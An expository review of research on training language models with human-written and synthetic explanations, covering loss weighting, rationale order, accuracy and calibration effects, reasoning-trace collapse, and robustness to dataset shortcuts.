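# Whether explanations in training data make language models reason better, and what human-written explanations cost

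## What it means to train a model on explanations

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. The model generates text by picking a token, appending it and repeating. Developers first train the model on a very large body of general text. They often then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with correct answers. Some fine-tuning sets also include a rationale for each answer, which is a written explanation of why the answer is right.

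In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) argue for adding explanations to training data on the grounds that people learn from both explanations and labelled examples, whereas models trained only for high accuracy often come to rely on shallow patterns in the data. But in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) raise the possibility that on some tasks a large model already knows, or can infer, everything a person could tell it about a question, so an explanation would add nothing.

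### Training examples and the loss

A training example has an input and a target. The input is the text the model reads, here a question, and the target is the text it should produce. In the plainest case the target is just a label, the bare answer. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its probabilities, so that the targets become more probable. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, describe this as minimising the cross-entropy loss over the training tokens. For a single example, counting only the tokens of the target, the loss is

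$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the $T$ target tokens, $y_{<t}$ are the target tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ are the model's parameters. The model assigns probability $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ to the correct token at position $t$, given the input and the earlier target tokens. With natural logarithms, a correct token adds about 0.11 to the sum if its probability is 0.9, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training repeatedly moves $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

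Adding a rationale makes the target longer but doesn't change the loss formula, which doesn't distinguish answer tokens from explanation tokens. Suppose the answer takes one token and the rationale twenty, and the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.5. The loss is then about 14.6, of which the answer accounts for 0.7, or less than five per cent. Training therefore adjusts the parameters mostly to fit the wording of the explanation. Camburu and colleagues encountered this imbalance and weighted the two parts separately, as $\alpha L_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{explanation}}$. They tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6, which gave the best accuracy on their validation data.

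### Three formats for the same example

Here is an invented commonsense question: "Dana leaves a tray of ice cubes on a sunny windowsill for three hours. What is in the tray when she comes back: sand, water or steam?" The label is "water", and a person might explain that sunlight warms ice past its melting point and that melted ice is water. A fine-tuning set can present this material in three ways.

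| Format | Target during training | What the model writes at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only | Water. | The answer, and nothing else |
| Reason-first | Sunlight warms ice past its melting point, and melted ice is water. The answer is water. | A rationale of its own, and only then the answer |
| Explain-after | The answer is water, because sunlight warms ice past its melting point, and melted ice is water. | The answer straight away; the rationale follows, and a user can cut it off |

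The order of the rationale $r$ and the answer $a$ matters because the model predicts each token from the text before it. Given an input $x$, a reason-first model produces $r$ with probability $p(r \mid x)$ and then $a$ with probability $p(a \mid x, r)$, so the answer depends partly on the rationale. An explain-after model produces $a$ with probability $p(a \mid x)$ and then $r$ with probability $p(r \mid x, a)$, so the rationale cannot affect the answer. If explain-after training raises accuracy, the gain must have come through the parameters, since training on explanations changes the same network that picks the answer. A gain from reason-first training could come from the same parameter changes or from the extra text at test time, and an accuracy score alone does not separate the two.

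Reason-first training also creates a mismatch between training and use. During training the earlier tokens come from the dataset, so the model always practises answering after a good rationale. At test time it continues from its own output, where early mistakes can build up. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fine-tuning on chains of thought (step-by-step text that comes before an answer), lists this build-up as a main weakness of the format. According to the survey, the format's strength is that the model can break a hard problem into easier ones. Explain-after models answer faster and avoid the build-up, but they have to reach the answer without first writing out those easier steps.

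Older papers use other names for these formats. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, call explaining first "reasoning" and explaining afterwards "rationalization". Unlike the formats in the table, their system and the explain-first system of Camburu and colleagues used one network to write the explanation and a separate network to read it and choose the answer. In the system of Camburu and colleagues, the second network never saw the original sentences.

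A training set can also keep answers and rationales in separate examples. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, fine-tuned models on an equal mix of problems with final answers and problems with full solutions. A short phrase after each problem indicated which one the model should produce.

All of these methods use the rationale as a target. Hase and Bansal distinguish this from using it as an input, which the model reads, and from using it as a prior, which constrains the parameters that training can reach. This distinction matters when comparing results, because a rationale in the input can give the answer away. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) includes a question about where in Spanish-speaking North America one can get a great cup of coffee, with a human rationale that names Mexico as a large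 coffee producer. The other options are a coffee shop, a diner, a kitchen and a canteen, so a model could choose "mexico" without reading the question, and high accuracy would partly reflect the work of the person who wrote the rationale.

### Kinds of explanation, and who writes them

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets with explanations. Some contain highlights, which are words, phrases or sentences that an annotator marks in the input. Others contain free text, which can use any words, and a smaller group contains structured explanations, such as chains of facts. One example pairs a sentence about a race dog running on a track with the claim that the dog is running around its owner's yard. A highlight can mark "track" and "yard", while a free-text explanation can state how they are related: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Similarly,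 an annotator can highlight "ice cubes" and "sunny" in the ice question, but no words in the question state that ice melts. Some papers also call highlights "rationales". The experiments on reasoning mostly use free text.

Rationales can be written by people or by models, and those written by models are called synthetic. Often a stronger teacher model writes the rationales and a student model trains on them, a process called distillation. A model can also train on its own rationales. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes STaR, a 2022 method in which a model generates reasoning traces (recorded chains of thought), keeps those that end in the correct answer, and fine-tunes on them. Because the filter checks only the answer, traces that reach the correct one by luck are also kept. Reinforcement learning has since taken this approach much further.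 The paper notes that the recipe for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, rewarded correct answers and proper formatting but did not directly assess the content of the traces.

### Five datasets

Most of the experiments with human-written explanations draw on a handful of datasets.

- e-SNLI has about 570,000 sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Camburu and colleagues hired 6,325 crowd workers, who highlighted the important words and then wrote an explanation around them.
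- CoS-E covers CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, with 8,560 questions in its first version and 10,962 in its second. Rajani and colleagues also used crowd workers, one per question.
- ECQA explains the same 10,962 questions again, at about 50 words each against about 7 in CoS-E. Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, hired a private firm whose annotators had to say why the right option is right and why each wrong one is wrong.
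- GSM8K has 8,500 grade-school maths word problems, 7,500 of them for training, each taking two to eight steps. Cobbe and colleagues paid contractors to write both the problems and the solutions.
- MATH has 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, 7,500 of them for training, with full worked solutions that Hendrycks and colleagues credit to the competition-mathematics community.

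Datasets described as "human-written" can include machine-generated text. The contractors who wrote GSM8K could start from questions that GPT-3 had drafted, and software later added the calculator annotations inside their solutions.

The origin of MATH is in dispute. Art of Problem Solving (2025), a company that runs the mathematics learning platform Alcumus, alleged in a takedown notice that the dataset appeared to be copied entirely from Alcumus. The hosting site has since blocked the download, according to Hugging Face's *Access to this dataset has been disabled*. If the company is right, these explanations were a commercial product, and the dataset's price of zero is a poor guide to what it would cost to write them again.

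### Three questions that are easy to run together

Three questions about a model fine-tuned on rationales can have different answers: whether its accuracy has risen, whether it now solves problems differently, and whether the explanations it writes accurately describe how it solves them.

The training set in the windowsill example might contain a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer but has nothing to do with why it is right. For example, "water" might happen to be the right option in nine out of ten questions that contain the word "sunny". A label-only model could learn to respond to "sunny" and ignore the ice. A second copy of the model, with explain-after training, could learn the same shortcut, get the same nine in ten right, and follow each answer with a sensible sentence about melting. Its explanations would then describe a method it doesn't use, and anyone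 who read only the explanations would think the training had worked.

Suppose a third copy, with reason-first training, actually works out what sunlight does to the object in the question. It can't score much higher on new questions from the same careless source, because the shortcut was already right nine times in ten. The difference shows when a question has Dana leaving out a dish of salt and includes both "water" and "salt" among the options. So the score can stay flat even when the model's method has changed. The score can also rise without a change of method, if the rationales only help the model spot more shortcuts of the same kind.

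*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. Measurements inside the network showed that it combined addition with something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and near 60. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one.

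### Plausibility, validity and faithfulness

In standard usage, plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's answer. An explanation can have one without the other. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that confusing the two is dangerous, since an explanation that convinces a reader but misdescribes the model may be worse than none.

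A trace is valid if each step is correct and follows from the ones before. Puduppully and colleagues define validity exactly for computer-generated maths problems. A program checks that each quantity in the trace is defined before it is used, that each step uses exactly the quantities it should, that the arithmetic is right, and that the last step defines the quantity to be found. A correct answer does not guarantee a valid trace. Hendrycks and colleagues show a small model correctly giving 8 as the minimum of an algebraic expression after a derivation that makes no sense.

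A valid explanation can still be unfaithful. The account of carrying the one is plausible and valid, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out the lookup. An explanation can also be faithful but neither plausible nor valid, as it would be if the careless model in the windowsill example wrote that it chose "water" because the question contained the word "sunny".

According to Barez and colleagues, an explanation is faithful only if its stated steps matter to the answer, so that replacing one with its negation would change the result. The answer must also depend on those steps and not on something the model leaves unsaid. The explanation must include every critical cause, though not every internal computation. They say that soundness, which is close to validity, is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly, but then list it among criteria that are jointly necessary. It seems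 cleaner to keep soundness separate from faithfulness. Chen and colleagues use the term differently, calling a model unfaithful when its rationale points to one answer and it gives another. A reader can see that mismatch in the text, unlike the unfaithfulness in the addition example.

Models trained on human explanations may not explain their own answers faithfully. ECQA's annotators explained why an answer is right without regard to any model, as Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that imitates their text learns to justify answers the way people do. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise argue that training a text generator on human explanations mainly makes its explanations plausible and doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. Readers can't judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who could already see how the model reached its answer wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers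 therefore use indirect tests, but according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, rather than asking whether it is faithful.

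## Accuracy with and without explanations in the training data

The direct way to measure how rationales affect accuracy is to train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with rationales and one without, and compare their scores. In 2021, Hase and Bansal reviewed four early studies that had used free-text explanations as training targets, beginning with Camburu and colleagues' work on e-SNLI, and reported that none had found an improvement in accuracy. They thought it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model could learn to write coherent explanations without improving at the task.

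In their own experiments, Hase and Bansal used explanations as inputs instead. For each new question, a search component fetched explanations of training questions, and the model read them before answering. This worked very well on an artificial task in which the model had to work out whether one integer occurred more often than another in a list of 20. Code numbers at the start of the list determined which two integers to compare. There were 500 main codes, with only ten training examples for each. Accuracy was about 62 per cent without explanations and above 98 per cent with explanations that listed the integers belonging to each code. Training on ten times as many examples without explanations raised accuracy to only 87 per cent.

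On e-SNLI and two other real datasets, the same method produced no significant gain at any training size. Hase and Bansal suggest several conditions that may not have been met. An explanation has to contain information the model couldn't infer for itself, it has to be useful for other questions, and the model has to be able to interpret it. One e-SNLI explanation is "Not all babies are blonde", which probably gives a pretrained language model no new information.

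Distillation produced clear gains. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2023), Ho, Schmid and Yun trained small models to produce a large model's rationale and then the answer. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), Shi, Bian and colleagues list this method among those that work well on reasoning tasks.

*Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained small T5 models to produce labels and rationales as separate tasks, with a different prefix for each. PaLM, a much larger Google model with 540 billion parameters, wrote the rationales. The loss was $L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{rationale}}$. With 12.5 per cent of e-SNLI, a student with 220 million parameters beat label-only training on the whole dataset. To do the same on three other datasets, it needed 25 per cent of ANLI, a harder set of the same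 kind, 75 per cent of CommonsenseQA and 80 per cent of SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. The saving was smallest on arithmetic, where later experiments that put the reasoning before the answer found the largest gains. A likely reason is that this student gave only the label at test time, without writing out its working.

### One model on eighteen tasks

By 2025 many developers added rationales by default when fine-tuning small models. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this practice on LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's 2023 model with seven billion parameters, using 18 datasets ranging from maths word problems to sentiment analysis. For each task they built a training set of 20,000 examples with rationales from GPT-3.5, keeping only rationales that ended in the correct answer. They gave one copy of the model reason-first training and another label-only training,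 with the same settings. At test time the model answered each question ten times with some randomness, and they scored its most frequent answer.

Accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. It rose by more than 40 points on all four maths datasets and also rose on both versions of ARC, a set of school science questions. Zhu and colleagues give exact changes for three tasks. Accuracy rose by 50.9 points on GSM8K, but fell by 9.2 points on QQP, which asks whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, and by 0.2 points on CR, a sentiment-analysis set.

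The count of 11 slightly overstates the harm, because it includes a change of only 0.2 points. When the researchers searched for better learning rates and training lengths, the drop in accuracy on QQP shrank from 9.2 points to 4.7, while the gain on GSM8K stayed the same. The harm to some tasks persisted when they tested other models, including Qwen-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, on six selected tasks, and when stronger models wrote the rationales.

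The maths gains may be somewhat inflated. GSM8K has only 7,500 training problems, so a set of 20,000 examples must repeat questions. In the reason-first set, a repeated question can have a new rationale, but its answer is always the same. If the label-only copy trained on the same 20,000 rows for three passes, it was trained on each answer about eight times, which makes memorisation more likely. This seems unlikely to explain most of a 50-point gap.

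### Confidence and calibration

The same experiment measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Confidence here was the share of the ten votes that went to the winning answer. Zhu and colleagues sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

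$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and the two terms on the right are the accuracy and the average confidence within the bin. A model whose answers each get nine votes out of ten, but are right only 40 per cent of the time, has an error of 0.5.

Label-only training made calibration much worse. On GSM8K, it raised the calibration error to 0.581, from 0.180 for the original model answering directly. The reason-first copy had an error of 0.037, lower than the original model's 0.082 when it wrote out its reasoning. Reason-first training gave better calibration than label-only training on 12 of the 18 tasks, and better calibration than the original model on three, one of them by only 0.004.

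Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on labels can still lower its loss on a question it already gets right by becoming more confident in its answer. When the target also includes a rationale, most of the loss comes from the rationale, so training does less to raise the model's confidence in the answer.

Across tasks, the change in calibration tracks the change in accuracy closely, with a correlation of 0.97. The fitted line is

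$$\Delta\text{ECE} = 0.7479 \times \Delta\text{Acc} + 0.0456$$

where a positive $\Delta\text{ECE}$ means that the error went down. On this line calibration improves unless accuracy falls by more than about six points, which fits the fact that more tasks improved in calibration than in accuracy. Part of the correlation is just arithmetic, however. If a model is overconfident throughout, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so every point of extra accuracy at the same confidence takes a point off the error.

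### Predicting the gain

Zhu and colleagues argue that both effects depend on how difficult a task is, and they tried three measures of difficulty. The length of GPT-3.5's rationales had no relation to the gain in accuracy. The length of rationales written by the original LLaMA-2 model had a correlation of 0.71 with it, and gave this line:

$$\Delta\text{Acc} = 0.0029 \times \text{length} - 0.5567$$

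The gain is a fraction, so 0.1 means ten percentage points. It is zero at a rationale length of 0.5567 / 0.0029, or about 192. Accuracy should fall on tasks with shorter rationales and rise on tasks with longer ones.

The paper doesn't state the unit of length, but it is probably characters. One table gives an average length of 233.3 for Winogrande, a set of puzzles about what a missing word refers to, while another gives an average rationale length of 32 tokens for the same dataset. The two figures may come from different batches of rationales, but they are too far apart for both to be in tokens. A break-even length of 192 characters is about 30 English words, or one or two sentences.

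This is a rough guide at best, because a correlation of 0.71 means that length accounts for only half of the variation between tasks. The line also applies only to rationales from LLaMA-2. The Winogrande figure of 233.3 comes from GPT-3.5's rationales, and using it in the formula would predict a gain of 12 points on a task where rationales lowered accuracy.

The third measure was the accuracy of the label-only model, and the paper prints its line as $\Delta\text{Acc} = 0.8031 \times \text{Acc}_{\text{FT}} + 0.6730$. This can't be right, since it predicts a gain of at least 67 points on every task. The corresponding plot has a reversed horizontal axis, with accuracy decreasing from left to right, and the paper describes the gains as rising along it. Gains must therefore get smaller as label-only accuracy gets higher, and the first coefficient should be negative:

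$$\Delta\text{Acc} = -0.8031 \times \text{Acc}_{\text{FT}} + 0.6730$$

The corrected line crosses zero at a label-only accuracy of about 84 per cent, above which rationales tend to hurt. The correlation is strong, at 0.93 in size, but again partly arithmetic, because the gain is calculated by subtracting label-only accuracy from reason-first accuracy. Adding $\text{Acc}_{\text{FT}}$ to both sides gives a predicted reason-first accuracy of about 0.67 plus a fifth of the label-only accuracy. The reason-first model should therefore score between 67 and 87 per cent on almost any task, which is a large improvement where the label-only model scores 20 per cent and a loss where it scores 95.

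### How a long rationale swamps a short label

Many of the tasks in that experiment ask a model to recognise something in a text, such as its topic or whether it is favourable. Shi and colleagues concentrated on language-understanding tasks, most of them of this sort. They collected 34 Chinese datasets covering 11 types of task. Hunyuan-turbo, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, wrote 252,507 rationales, and it saw the correct label before explaining it. The researchers then fine-tuned chat models from the Qwen1.5 family, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and tested them on five of the task types. They compared five training methods:

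- Label-Only trains on the answer alone.
- Reason is reason-first training.
- Explain is explain-after training.
- Mix puts labels and rationales in separate examples and shuffles them into the same batches (a batch is the group of examples behind one training step).
- Align also separates them, but puts both examples for a question in the same batch and computes the loss on labels separately from the loss on rationales.

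The table gives average scores over the five tasks and scores on commonsense reading comprehension, the task with the longest rationales. All scores are percentages.

| Training | How the model answers | 0.5B, average | 7B, average | 0.5B, commonsense reading | 7B, commonsense reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Directly | 24.00 | 62.87 | 40.11 | 67.32 |
| Label-Only | Directly | 73.39 | 88.51 | 56.61 | 89.45 |
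| Reason | Rationale first | 61.25 | 80.02 | 41.28 | 68.33 |
| Explain | Directly | 68.09 | 84.42 | 50.57 | 77.32 |
| Mix | Directly | 70.47 | 86.98 | 51.03 | 82.85 |
| Mix | Rationale first | 64.13 | 81.96 | 41.33 | 72.07 |
| Align | Directly | 77.03 | 88.81 | 62.78 | 90.17 |
| Align | Rationale first | 65.50 | 81.81 | 43.89 | 74.45 |

Reason-first training gives the lowest accuracy at both model sizes. On commonsense reading, it leaves the 7B model's accuracy about the same, while Label-Only training raises it by 22 points. Align is the only method that scores higher than Label-Only.

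Shi and colleagues trace the problem to the way training averages the loss. The usual loss is an average over all target tokens in the batch, whether they belong to a label or a rationale:

$$L_{\text{Mix}} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{label}} + n_{\text{rationale}}}\left(\sum_{\text{label}} \ell + \sum_{\text{rationale}} \ell\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one token and the two $n$ are the numbers of tokens. Suppose a label is one token long and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, which is a loss of 2.30. The rationale has 199 tokens with an average loss of 0.50. The total is 101.8, and the average over 200 tokens is 0.509. If the model learns the label perfectly, the average falls to 0.498, an improvement of about two per cent. The model could improve by the same amount with no change on the label if its average loss on the rationale fell from 0.50 to 0.488, for instance because it predicted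 stock phrases slightly better. Real rationales can be longer. On the five test tasks they average between 222 and 497 units, which could be characters or tokens.

Align takes the two averages separately and adds them:

$$L_{\text{Align}} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{label}}}\sum_{\text{label}} \ell \;+\; \frac{1}{n_{\text{rationale}}}\sum_{\text{rationale}} \ell$$

In the example the loss is now 2.30 + 0.50 = 2.80, and learning the label removes 82 per cent of it. The length of the rationale no longer matters. Camburu and colleagues had already weighted the two losses in 2018, and Hsieh and colleagues used a very similar formula. The weighting matters, since Align scores 6.6 points higher than Mix at 0.5B and 1.8 points higher at 7B with the same labels and rationales.

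Align's lead over Label-Only is less certain. It is 3.6 points at 0.5B and 2.9 at 1.8B, but only 0.3 at 7B and 0.4 at 32B. On stance detection at 7B, Align scored 94.51 in the main comparison and Label-Only scored 94.41. In a separate experiment on how to weight the two losses, the 7B model with equal weights scored only 94.05 on the same task. The claim that Align is consistently better is therefore supported for the small models, but at 7B the difference may be noise.

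Rationales helped smaller models more than larger ones on tasks that were absent from training. The researchers trained on all task types but one, then evaluated on the one left out. Align beat Label-Only by an average of 8.1 points at 0.5B parameters, 4.2 at 1.8B and 1.1 at 7B, each from a single training run. On Chinese linguistics, the smallest model scored 7.7 without training, 26.9 with Label-Only and 41.1 with Align.

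Shi and colleagues also point out that the 7B Align model rivals an untuned 72B model. It does so on two of the four tasks, scoring 81.4 against 80.0 on reading comprehension and 89.4 against 89.2 on stance detection. The 7B Label-Only model scored 80.8 and 87.0 on these tasks, so the result is due mostly to fine-tuning on many related tasks rather than to the rationales. On commonsense reading, the larger model scored much higher, 84.6 against 73.1.

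### Why multi-step problems gain and recognition tasks lose

The table shows accuracy losses from both training and test time. At 7B, the Explain model scores 4.1 points lower than Label-Only. It answers before it explains, so this loss must come from training. The Align model can answer with or without writing a rationale first. It scores 7.0 points lower when it writes one, and because its parameters are the same either way, that loss arises at test time.

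Shi and colleagues examined test questions that the 7B Align model got right when it answered directly but wrong when it reasoned first, 200 from each of two tasks. Annotators found that most of the errors came from misreading the text, not from faulty logic. In one question, a man says that his company finishes work at 4:30 on Thursdays and at 5:00 on other days, and that he isn't sure about overtime at weekends. The correct answer to when he finishes on Saturdays is "uncertain", but the model counted Saturday as one of the "other days" and chose 5:00.

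Zhu and colleagues sorted 100 errors of the same kind from their own experiment. The rationale was illogical in 57, sensible but beside the point in 18, and only a restatement of the question in 23. The final answer contradicted the rationale in just 2. In one case, the model was given a news item about Sun Microsystems, a computer company, postponing a conference. It wrote about the company's decision and labeled the story as business, but the correct label was science and technology.

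They also replaced the rationales with meaningless filler tokens on three tasks where rationales had done harm. Accuracy returned to the label-only level, and they concluded that the harm comes from the meaning of the rationales, not from the format or the extra computation. But the test doesn't rule out swamping. The filler was a fixed numbered sequence, which a model soon learns to predict almost perfectly, so the filler's loss drops to nearly zero and no longer outweighs the label's. Bad reasoning at test time and too little weight on the label during training could both have contributed to the original harm.

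A model that answers a word problem directly has to do every step inside the network before it produces the first token of the answer. Writing the steps down avoids this, but mistakes can build up. Suppose, with invented figures, that each step is right 97 per cent of the time and that one wrong step spoils the answer. Five steps then succeed about 86 per cent of the time. That would improve accuracy on word problems if the model got only 20 per cent right by answering directly, but reduce it on classifying the sentiment of reviews if the model already got 92 per cent right that way.

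### Fine-tuning models that already reason

LLaMA-2 and Qwen1.5 did not, by default, reason at length before answering. Reasoning models do, and they put this reasoning trace between special markers. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, found that when developers fine-tune reasoning models on ordinary data without traces, the models keep answering but often stop producing complete traces.

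The training data contained 2,674 chemistry questions, each with an explanation followed by a final answer, but no traces in the separate place where the model normally reasons. For comparison, Twist and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, write traces for the same questions and obtained them for 90 per cent of the questions. They tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters on 256 questions from each test set. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and each figure after fine-tuning has an uncertainty of up to about seven points.

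| Model | Chemistry: before | Chemistry: tuned without traces | Chemistry: tuned with traces | GSM8K: before | GSM8K: tuned without traces | GSM8K: tuned with traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.9 | 54.1 | 50.8 | 95.3 | 79.5 | 96.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 23.8 | 19.9 | 10.9 | 96.5 | 41.4 | 21.1 |
| Llama-R1-8B | 32.4 | 54.5 | 55.3 | 85.9 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| Nemotron-7B | 34.0 | 53.5 | 44.7 | 94.5 | 92.4 | 92.8 |

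After training on data without reasoning traces, Qwen3-8B went from writing complete traces on 73 per cent of chemistry questions to writing none. Its accuracy on those questions nearly doubled, so the score alone would not have revealed the change. On GSM8K, which it hadn't trained on, complete traces fell from 98 to 60 per cent and accuracy fell by 16 points. When it did complete a trace on GSM8K, it was right 98 per cent of the time. Twist and colleagues infer that models like this one reason less often after such training, but no less well.

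On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B left the trace empty on about 22 per cent of questions and broke off partway through it on another 18 per cent. A response that breaks off has no separate final answer, so it presumably counts as wrong. If so, the model must have been right on about 93 per cent of the questions where it left the trace empty, and most of the lost accuracy would come from unfinished traces rather than skipped ones. A model that skips the trace may also still reason in the visible part of its response, as in the training examples.

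Adding GPT-5-mini's traces didn't clearly raise chemistry accuracy for any of the four models. The largest gain was 0.8 points, for Llama-R1-8B. The traces protected Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K but made Olmo-3-7B much worse, mostly because it stopped writing before it closed its trace.

Another remedy, which needs no new traces, is to put an empty trace in each training example and exclude it from the loss, so that training doesn't reward the model for leaving its trace empty. With this change, Qwen3-8B scored 96.5 per cent on GSM8K and completed nearly all its traces there, but it scored only 42.8 per cent on chemistry, 11 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

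These results limit how far the older ones apply to current models. A 50-point gain on GSM8K is only possible for a model that starts at 50 per cent or lower, and the four reasoning models started between 86 and 97 per cent. On recognition tasks, Shi and colleagues' experiments suggest that both the harm and the benefit shrink as models grow. Reason trailed Label-Only by 12.1 points at 0.5B but by only 4.4 at 32B, while Align's advantage nearly disappeared. A much larger model might therefore lose or gain little, but that extrapolates from four sizes of one older family, the largest far smaller than a frontier model. The loss of traces persisted in the somewhat larger Qwen3-14B, which also stopped completing them on chemistry questions after ordinary fine-tuning.

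## Whether the benefit carries over to unfamiliar cases

Most of the accuracy scores so far come from test questions drawn from the same source as the training questions. As in the windowsill example, a model that relies on a shortcut can score as well on such questions as one that has learned the reasons. To tell the two apart, we need questions on which the shortcut and the real reasons lead to different answers. Such questions are often out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the examples the model trained on. Shi and colleagues' test on task types left out of training, where rationales helped small models most, is a partial check, but they didn't design it to catch any particular shortcut.

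### Shortcuts in SNLI

SNLI is the collection of sentence pairs to which Camburu and colleagues added explanations to make e-SNLI. One of its spurious correlations is word overlap. When the second sentence reuses most of the words in the first, the label is "entailment", meaning that the first implies the second, far more often than chance would predict. A model could therefore do well by counting shared words. It would be right that "A man plays a guitar on stage" implies "A man plays a guitar". It would be wrong that "The gardener thanked the pilot" implies "The pilot thanked the gardener", although those two sentences share every word. (Both pairs are invented.)

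Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, searched the training data for such patterns. For each feature of the input and each label, they computed a z-statistic, which in its standard form is

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training pairs with the feature, $\hat{p}$ is the share of those pairs that have the label, and $p_0$ is the share expected if the feature and label are unrelated, which is one third for SNLI's three labels. If a word occurs in 900 pairs and 450 of them are contradictions, $z$ is about 10.6. An overlap of at least 80 per cent had a $z$ of 140 with entailment, the highest of any feature. For contradiction, $z$ was 81 for "sleeping", 68 for "nobody" and 51 for "cat". The first sentence in each SNLI pair is a photo caption, and crowd workers who needed a false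 description apparently often wrote that somebody was asleep or that nobody was there.

Ross and colleagues counted any feature with a $z$ above 2 as an artefact. This threshold is low, since a word that appears in 900 pairs would exceed it if 329 of those pairs were contradictions, instead of the expected 300. By this measure, SNLI had 3,496 artefacts and CommonsenseQA had 43. The strongest in CommonsenseQA was the word "fountain", with a $z$ of only 3.5, and some of the 43 could be due to chance.

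### Human-written rationales and robustness

Ross and colleagues then tested whether human-written rationales make a model less dependent on these shortcuts. They fine-tuned two sizes each of T5, BART and GPT-2, ranging from 140 to 774 million parameters. The rationales came from e-SNLI and the part of ECQA that explains why the right option is right. Training sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples for SNLI and from 1,000 to 7,598 for CommonsenseQA. They repeated each setting with five or ten random seeds and trained more than 700 models in all.

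Ross and colleagues used the explain-after format. They included a second copy of each example with only its label, because early trials without these copies gave worse results. They suspected that the models in those trials had overfitted to writing rationales, which resembles the swamping problem that Shi and colleagues later described.

Ross and colleagues tested the SNLI models on several sets of pairs besides the ordinary test set. HANS contains pairs that experts constructed to catch models relying on surface features such as word overlap. CAD contains pairs that people edited so that the correct label changed. From SNLI's own test set, they also picked out a "hard" subset of 333 pairs on which the artefacts point to the wrong label, and an "easy" subset of 76 on which they point to the right one. A last subset contained pairs that a classifier got wrong when given only the second sentence.

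The table shows results for BART-large with 1,000 training examples. Accuracy is in per cent, and the uncertainties are standard errors over five seeds.

| Test | Label-only training | Change with rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI test | 84.6 | +1.1 ± 0.2 |
| CAD | 71.2 | +1.8 ± 0.3 |
| HANS | 50.2 | +0.4 ± 0.2 |
| Pairs misjudged from the second sentence alone | 73.7 | +1.6 ± 0.4 |
| Hard subset | 73.8 | +2.0 ± 0.9 |
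| Gap between easy and hard subsets | 14.7 | −2.0 ± 1.9 |

Rationales helped on every test, but not by much. The two-point gain on the hard subset is about seven of 333 pairs. The HANS result is the most informative because half of its pairs are entailments, so a model that always answered "entailment" would score 50. BART-large scored 50.2 without rationales and 50.6 with them, so a thousand human explanations barely reduced its reliance on the strongest shortcut in the data.

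The other BART model and the GPT-2 models also became more robust on SNLI when training data were scarce. With more data, the effect tended to reverse. BART-base and both GPT-2 models did worse on the hard pairs than the same models trained only on labels, and BART-base also did worse on HANS. BART-large did not show this decline. Results for the T5 models were mixed. Rationales lowered their HANS scores at every training size, but T5-large had a smaller gap between easy and hard pairs with 5,000 or more examples. The pattern on CommonsenseQA was similar but weaker, and nearly all the gains on hard questions were about the same size as the uncertainty.

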